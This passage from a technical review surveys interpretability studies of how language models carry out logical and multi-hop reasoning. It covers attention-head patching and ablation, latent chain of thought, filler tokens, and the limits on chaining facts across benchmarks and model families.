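They then copied the output of one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. The score has the same form as Hong and colleagues' score, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the clean preference is fully restored. A head counts as a reading head if patching it at the changed tokens gives a high score, and as a decision head if patching it at the token just before the decision does.

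These names do not correspond to Chen and colleagues' categories. A reading head acts at the changed fact or rule and helps encode that text, whereas Chen and colleagues' fact-retrieval heads act at later tokens and attend to the truth values given earlier. A fact-retrieval head that acted just before the choice would count as a decision head here.

### Few decision heads, many reading heads

Nguyen and colleagues tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen3. For each decision, they took the highest-scoring 3% of heads (30 of the 1,024 in Llama) and patched them all at once on new problems. This restored nearly all of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs for choosing a premise or a rule, and about 60–85% for the decision to stop. The sets of heads for different decisions partly overlap. As in Hong and colleagues' test, the rest of the model kept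 running, so these heads carry the information that changes the decision but could not make the decision alone.

Rule selection was the most concentrated in a few heads. A single head in Llama restored more than 30% of the difference, and the strongest heads in the Qwen models restored more than 20%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that selecting a rule needs few heads because the model has already written the premise, which narrows the possible rules.

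Reading heads had much weaker effects, except for those acting on the premise just written. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that several heads encode the same information and that backup heads compensate when one is missing. The rankings also suggest this redundancy. When they repeated the search with prompts in ordinary English, the overlap in top heads was mostly 80–100% for selecting premises and rules, but for most reading roles it fell to roughly 40–70% as they included more heads. The English prompts kept the same sequence of steps, so these results do not show that free-form reasoning would use the same heads.

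In all five models, reading heads lie in earlier layers than decision heads. This ordering resembles the facts phase in Chen and colleagues' study and, like that phase, would partly appear in any transformer.

More surprisingly, the order of the decisions across layers differs from the order in which the model writes them. The model writes the premise first, then stops or continues, then writes the rule. In Llama, the main heads that match rule conditions to premises, and so decide whether to stop, are in layers 13 and 14. The main heads for choosing a rule are in layers 17 and 28, and those for choosing a premise are in layers 18 and 30. Nguyen and colleagues report a common order across the models, from condition matching to rule selection to stopping. But they define condition matching as the stopping decision, so Llama's layer numbers are a clearer guide to the order.

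They take the mismatch between layer order and written order as a sign that the organisation is intrinsic to the models. But the model makes each decision at a different token, after a full pass through its layers, so the premise is already in the text by the time layer 17 helps to choose a rule. The layer numbers therefore show how deep in the network the model settles each choice, not which choice it makes first. Choosing a premise may take more layers, since the premise has to be a known fact, fit an available rule and follow the search order.

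Nguyen and colleagues also measured how pairs of heads depend on each other. In Llama, information about rule conditions passes from a reading head in layer 10 to a decision head in layer 14, and one head in layer 17 helps choose both premises and rules. They let all other components respond during this test, so the information may travel through intermediate heads or MLP layers.

### Removing the heads

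Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models need these heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero at every token of the prompt and the generated text. For each decision they removed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads (eight of each in Phi-4), or about 1% of all heads. The table gives the percentage of correct reasoning steps on synthetic problems with seven solved examples. The last column shows how many outputs still followed the required format when the heads for all three decisions were removed.

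| Model | Without premise heads | Without stopping heads | Without rule heads | Without all three | Valid format without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4 | 36.3 | 60.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With no heads removed, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of steps right on this kind of problem and Llama about 50%. Removing random heads did far less harm than removing the selected heads, even when Nguyen and colleagues drew the random heads from the same layers. The result for the rule heads is the most convincing, because without them all four models kept the format in every output but got almost every step wrong, apart from Phi-4, which got 8.4% right.

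Accuracy also fell on two established benchmarks. On ProofWriter, which has three possible answers, it fell to between 33% and 41% with all three sets removed, close to guessing. On PrOntoQA, where guessing gives 50%, it fell to 35% in Phi-4 and below 1% in the other three models. Llama kept writing until it reached the length limit without giving an answer, and the Qwen models mostly stopped following the answer format, so scores that low do not measure faulty logic.

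Phi-4 is a better test because almost all its outputs remained well formed. In one, it concluded that Rex, a jompus, was a numpus, and cited the rule that numpuses are fruity, which doesn't support that conclusion. It still copied its new conclusions correctly into the list of known facts. The ablation had damaged the model's ability to match premises to rules, but not its ability to copy.

The heads also matter for tasks other than logic, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, removing the heads for one decision did more harm than removing random heads in Llama and Qwen3-4B, but about the same in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Removing all three sets lowered MMLU scores further, although by less than it lowered scores on the logic benchmarks. Some of these heads may help the models use any information in a prompt.

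Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that setting outputs to zero may account for part of the drop, including on MMLU. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers only partly controls for this, because the selected heads might normally write larger vectors. Zeroing them would then disturb the model more, regardless of the information they carry. The patching results do not depend on zeroing, so they are stronger evidence for what the heads contribute to each decision.

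### Steps in hidden vectors

A model can also gain extra passes through its layers without writing words, by feeding a hidden vector back in as its next input. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined whether these vectors hold successive steps. They trained a three-layer model with a method called CODI, in which the same network learns to write out each step and to reach a similar internal state after six hidden vectors. Each step of the task multiplies the current number by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

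sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

On two-hop problems, the intermediate result s₂ could be read from all six vectors. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, x₂, and restored clean activations one position at a time. Restoring the activation at the marker that opens the hidden steps, after the second layer, recovered every correct answer. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but later vectors recovered none. When they changed the last input, x₃, restoring the hidden vectors had no effect, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered every answer. So the model computes s₂ in the hidden steps, takes x₃ almost directly from the prompt and combines the two at the end.

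With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate results could be read reliably. Liang and Pan explain this by how much earlier information the task makes unnecessary. Multiplying by an input of 10, for example, reduces the fifty possible values of the previous result to five, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. When the modulus was prime, multiplying by any nonzero input kept all the values distinct. Accuracy then dropped, and the signs of step-by-step computation largely disappeared.

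The same kind of forgetting is possible in logic problems when the gate variable alone determines the answer. Extra passes therefore do not guarantee that a model works through every step. A test of hidden steps in logic would need problems in which each intermediate value affects the answer.

### Reaching the answer without the usual heads

Written steps can also compensate for missing heads. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) showed this in Gemma-4-26B, a model that processes images as well as text. The model saw two pictures with the same pattern, such as small–large–small, and had to choose between a picture with that pattern and one with the same objects in a different arrangement.

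| Heads set to zero | Chose the matching pattern, direct answer | Chose the matching pattern, with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest pattern head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest pattern heads | 50% | 100% |

Without its three strongest pattern heads, the model did no better than chance when it answered directly, but writing out its reasoning restored perfect accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning uses a separate, language-based route. Each result comes from only 60 judgements on one type of pattern, but the difference between them is large.

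This doesn't conflict with the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues observed, because they removed heads identified during written reasoning, while Minegishi and colleagues removed heads that matter for direct answers. The corresponding test for Qwen3 would be to remove the fact-retrieval heads identified from one-word answers and then let the model write out the value of each part of the expression. If accuracy recovered, the model would need those heads to answer directly but not to solve the problem.

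In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues report that a long enough chain of thought let the model solve some problems it had failed when answering directly, though they give no figures. They suggest that the model had settled on an answer too early or had not gathered enough information at the query token. Either is possible, but writing out the reasoning also lets the model look up each fact again and evaluate the expression in smaller pieces, so we cannot tell from this result which part of the direct computation had failed.

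## How far the findings hold across models, rules and longer chains

Almost everything known about how Qwen3 directly answers logic problems comes from problems it gets right. Each model's success rate, and the kinds of problems it solves, therefore limit what the experiments can show about other models and harder tasks.

### Accuracy on PropLogic-MI

Chen and colleagues tested four models on all 20,000 pairs of prompts in both orders. The table gives each model's accuracy on the clean prompts and its dual-correct rate, the percentage of pairs in its dual-correct pool. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy and a 25% dual-correct rate.

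| Model | Clean, facts first | Dual-correct, facts first | Clean, expression first | Dual-correct, expression first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

Putting the expression first costs both Qwen3 models about 13 points of clean accuracy, while Mistral does slightly better in that order.

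The two prompts in a pair have opposite answers, so a model that gets only one right has given the same answer to both. Nearly all of Qwen3's errors are of this kind, in which its answer doesn't change when the fact does. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B gets 86.98% of clean prompts and 88.17% of corrupted prompts right, and both right in 75.44% of pairs. It gets both wrong in 0.29% of pairs, and this figure is at most 0.5% for either model size in either order.

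This also means that Qwen3's pools contain few lucky guesses, because a model guessing independently on each prompt would get both wrong as often as it got both right. Chen and colleagues report accuracy on corrupted prompts only for Qwen3, so the same check is not possible for Llama and Mistral.

The experiments can use about three-quarters of the pairs for Qwen3 with the facts first, but only 35–40% for the other two models. Running them only on pairs that all four models answer correctly would prevent differences between these selections from being mistaken for differences in mechanism. This would still leave out failures, and without the same measurements on failed pairs, we cannot tell whether the layer phases help a model succeed or also appear when it fails.

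### Rules and hops are hard to separate

The two Qwen3 models have almost the same overall accuracy, but the larger one is better at one-hop problems and worse at two-hop problems in both orders. The accuracies for individual rules suggest an explanation other than the larger model being better at evaluating expressions and worse at chaining them.

| Rule | 8B, facts first | 8B, expression first | 14B, facts first | 14B, expression first |
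|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 84.8 | 84.4 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Associative | 92.1 | 61.8 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| Commutative | 99.8 | 92.0 | 98.1 | 94.4 |
| De Morgan | 80.4 | 80.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Distributive | 72.8 | 76.8 | 71.5 | 88.8 |
| Average of these five | 86.0 | 79.2 | 92.7 | 88.9 |
| All one-hop problems | 86.4 | 79.1 | 92.6 | 88.3 |
| Contradiction | 64.0 | 49.4 | 54.1 | 48.1 |
| Domination | 95.9 | 62.5 | 88.6 | 50.3 |
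| Double negation | 84.8 | 72.7 | 87.1 | 70.3 |
| Excluded middle | 98.7 | 72.9 | 86.1 | 51.4 |
| Idempotent | 92.1 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 76.5 |
| Identity | 91.4 | 79.4 | 96.7 | 77.2 |
| Average of these six | 87.8 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 62.3 |
| All two-hop problems | 87.6 | 69.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 |

In every column, the average accuracy for the first five rules is within a point of the one-hop accuracy, and the average for the other six is within a point of the two-hop accuracy. The dataset's counts also suggest that the first five rules supply only one-hop pairs and the other six supply mostly two-hop pairs. Chen and colleagues describe the rules as nearly balanced, which means about 1,818 pairs each. The last six rules involve only one variable and allow at most 432 different one-hop prompts in total, so nearly all their pairs must be two-hop. If the first five rules supply only one-hop pairs, the one-hop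 total should be 5 × 20,000/11 + 432, which rounds to 9,523, exactly the number in the dataset.

So a two-hop problem in PropLogic-MI is almost always a one-variable rule inside a definition. The paper's sample templates include two-hop problems that define a variable as "A and B", but these can make up only a small part of the data. The larger model's weakness at two hops could therefore come from difficulty with certain one-variable rules rather than with the extra hop. An experimenter could test this by asking about the same De Morgan expression both directly and through a definition.

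A further problem is that three of the one-variable rules make the derived variable B constant. In "A is True, B = (A and not A), C is True. B or C is", for example, B is False whatever the value of A. Every two-hop answer depends on some fact, because the 192 prompts whose answer stays the same under any change to the facts are all one-hop. When B is constant, that fact can only be the gate, C, and the correct answer is always C's stated value.

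About 5,260 two-hop pairs, half the total, use contradiction, domination or excluded middle, which make the derived variable constant. A model could solve all of these pairs by copying the gate, but Qwen3-14B scores between 48% and 51% on the three rules when the expression comes first. It almost never gets both prompts in a pair wrong, so it must give the same answer to both in at least about half of these pairs. For example, it may answer "False" whenever the prompt contains a contradiction.

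Chen and colleagues find that patching the facts in late layers has a larger effect in two-hop problems than in one-hop problems, and take this as evidence that models return to the facts when reasoning is harder. But in half of the two-hop pairs the changed fact is the gate, which the final question names, so a model could be reading it there for the first time rather than returning to it. Averaging over facts also reduces the measured effect more in one-hop problems, which state two or three facts, than in typical two-hop problems, which state two.

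Chen and colleagues average their results for most of the mechanisms over rules, but acknowledge that individual rules need closer analysis. Averages can hide differences between rules and models. Placing the expression first, for example, lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy on associative problems by 30 points but raises Qwen3-14B's accuracy on distributive problems by 17.

### What recurs in all four models

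| Finding | What recurs | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer phases | Facts, then expression, then query, in both orders and at both hop counts | Llama and Mistral reach the first two phases earlier than Qwen3 and depend more on the query block |
| Boundary tokens | Fact values matter early and the query token late | The query token outweighs the facts in Llama; Qwen3 has the strongest effects at the facts |
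| Lookup of facts at variables | No clear effect in every model | Clearest in Qwen3-14B, negligible in Mistral |
| Late effect at the facts | Larger in two-hop problems | Most visible in Llama and Mistral |
| Attention-head roles | Heads with each of the three labels | Ablation separates the roles clearly only in Qwen3 |

The order of the phases has the best support, because it rests on comparisons between parts of the prompt within one model and does not require different models to solve the same problems. The comparison of late effects between models is weaker. Chen and colleagues chose Llama's layer groups to match the phases they had observed in it, so its late group starts at layer 16. Mistral also has 32 layers, but its late group starts at layer 24. An effect in layers 16 to 23 therefore counts as late in Llama and as middle in Mistral.

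The mix of head roles also differs between models. When the prompt gives the facts first, 175 of the 370 labelled heads in Qwen3-8B are fact-retrieval heads, compared with 98 of 323 in Llama and 97 of 314 in Mistral. Putting the expression first raises the number of splitting heads from 66 to 116 in Qwen3-8B and from 87 to 170 in Qwen3-14B. The models' weights are the same in both orders, so a label describes how a head behaves on one prompt layout rather than a fixed function.

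Earlier work suggests that broad strategies should transfer between models better than individual heads do. According to Chen and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) observed that the heads carrying out a function may change during training and with model size, while the overall algorithm stays the same. For propositional logic, evidence about the effect of size is thin. Chen and colleagues compare only two sizes of one model family. Hong and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, but more parallel paths in the larger model.

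### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

PropLogic-MI covers chains of at most two hops. Much of the evidence about longer chains comes from questions about world knowledge, such as "What is the capital of the country where the author of Hamlet was born?" To answer this question step by step, a model would recall Shakespeare, then England, then London. If each step happened in later layers than the one before, Shakespeare should become readable from the model's activations first and London last.

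Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions of two to four hops with GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used only questions where the model answered both the full question and every step correctly. Their method, Patchscopes, copies the vector at one token and layer into a placeholder in a separate prompt, which leads the model to describe what the placeholder stands for. If the description names Shakespeare, the copied vector held information about Shakespeare.

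The table gives the average earliest layer at which each item was readable in Llama. Liu and colleagues read the first intermediate entity from the last token of the subject ("Hamlet" in the example) and the answer from the last token of the question. The final column covers questions where both were readable.

| Hops | First intermediate entity | Final answer | Questions where the answer appeared first |
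|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

At four hops, the answer appears on average in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They report no inversion at two hops, but this holds only on average, since the answer came first in more than a third of those questions.

The inversion is less certain than these averages suggest. Vectors from early layers often produce random descriptions, which may name a common country or city by chance. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the questions, the gap at four hops shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, the first intermediate entity still appeared before the answer, at layer 5.37 on average compared with 9.47 for the answer.

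Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. They describe the result as a sum over possible routes:

P(answer) = sum over routes of P(route) × P(answer given that route)

A model can work through each intermediate entity or go directly from the wording to a likely answer. A test of the direct route replaced activations in a normal run with activations from a run in which noise had been added to the subject. In GPT-J, doing this in early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer more than doing it at the subject. In Llama, where inversion is clearest, the effect at the end of the question was much weaker than at the subject, so the early trace of the answer has relatively little influence on the output there.

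A model has less opportunity to use such a route in logic problems. Training text may link Hamlet with London directly, and the word "capital" already narrows the possible answers. PropLogic-MI assigns truth values to random letters, so the model has to read the facts. A comparable shortcut exists in problems such as "R or S" with S True, where the model can answer before it has derived R. Comparing the layer at which the answer appears in these problems and in problems that need R would show whether Qwen3 uses the shortcut.

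Other evidence from two-hop recall fits the step-by-step order. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions to measure the effect of individual heads in GPT-2 Large. The heads that mainly affected the intermediate entity tended to lie in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer, although many heads affected both.

### Why the second hop fails

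A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. According to Pan and colleagues, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen because the model identifies the intermediate entity in too late a layer. Copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones corrected some of these errors, because the model then had enough layers left for the second step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found another cause by training eight-layer transformers on 40,000 invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. The training data also included two-hop questions that used 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

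After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even when the first did not. If the second fact came from the 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model could recall that fact in isolation.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the entity and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, starting from the intermediate entity. They learn to do this only for facts that appear as the second hop in training.

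A linear function could predict the final layer's vector from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers do more processing for two-hop questions. Training the upper layers to use the missing facts from hidden vectors improved accuracy on the failing questions. A simpler remedy was sharing parameters between the lower four and upper four layers, after which accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact came from the 5% and 84% when both did.

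Larger models can fail in a similar way. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

When the prompt states the facts, any layer can read them through attention, so where the model stores a fact in its weights matters less. But the model may still be limited by which layers can combine truth values. If Qwen3 could evaluate "or" only in layers 10 to 16, a value derived in layer 20 would come too late for those layers to use. To test this, researchers could take two-hop problems the model failed and copy the vector that holds the derived value from layer 20 back to layer 8.

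Some models struggle with two-hop reasoning even when the prompt states the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. One test gave the birth years of three people, including Ann, and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. No other model reliably beat guessing.

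These models have more than enough layers for two lookups, so they fail because they haven't learned to combine them. They had none of the later training that commercial models get, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning from the prompt early in pretraining. A model the size of Qwen3-8B may therefore have none of its mechanisms. Longer chains are probably even harder to learn, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that the training data needed to reason without writing out the steps grows exponentially with the number of hops.

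### How many hops the largest models manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) measured how many recalled facts commercial models can chain when they must answer immediately. One two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The table compares accuracy with and without filler, which here is the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Filler adds no information but gives the model more positions at which to compute.

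| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, a much older model, reached 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and every model was at or near chance on four. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users cannot turn off Gemini's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that returned such reasoning as wrong, and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores.

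Models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop and repeated the problem and the tables. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Repetition helps get around the causal mask, because tokens in the second copy can attend to everything in the first. This setup is closer to logic problems, and the result suggests that recalling facts limits these models more than the number of lookups does. The measurements date from January 2026 and do not cover the stronger models released since, so they are best read as a lower bound for current systems.

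*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal activity of two very large models, DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Its closest task to PropLogic-MI is a system of equations such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21. What is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With filler, the share of these problems solved rose from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2.

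Brauer and colleagues decoded DeepSeek V3's vectors into likely output tokens, averaging over 500 problems. Without filler tokens, all the steps took place at the answer position, with the starting values readable in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 filler dots after the question, the same values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The order without filler matches step-by-step computation across layers and shows no inversion, but decoding alone does not prove that the model uses each value.

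The evidence for filler tokens is also causal. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the keys and values stored at 100 filler dots from one problem into the other. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the other problem's answer. The dots can therefore hold intermediate results, much like the register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' small transformer.

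When DeepSeek V3 was given a prompt containing filler and failed to add two recalled numbers, both numbers were usually still readable but their sum was not, so the error lay in combining them. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) identifies internal representations in Claude models that a model is ready to put into words, and reports that these carry the intermediate steps of unwritten reasoning.
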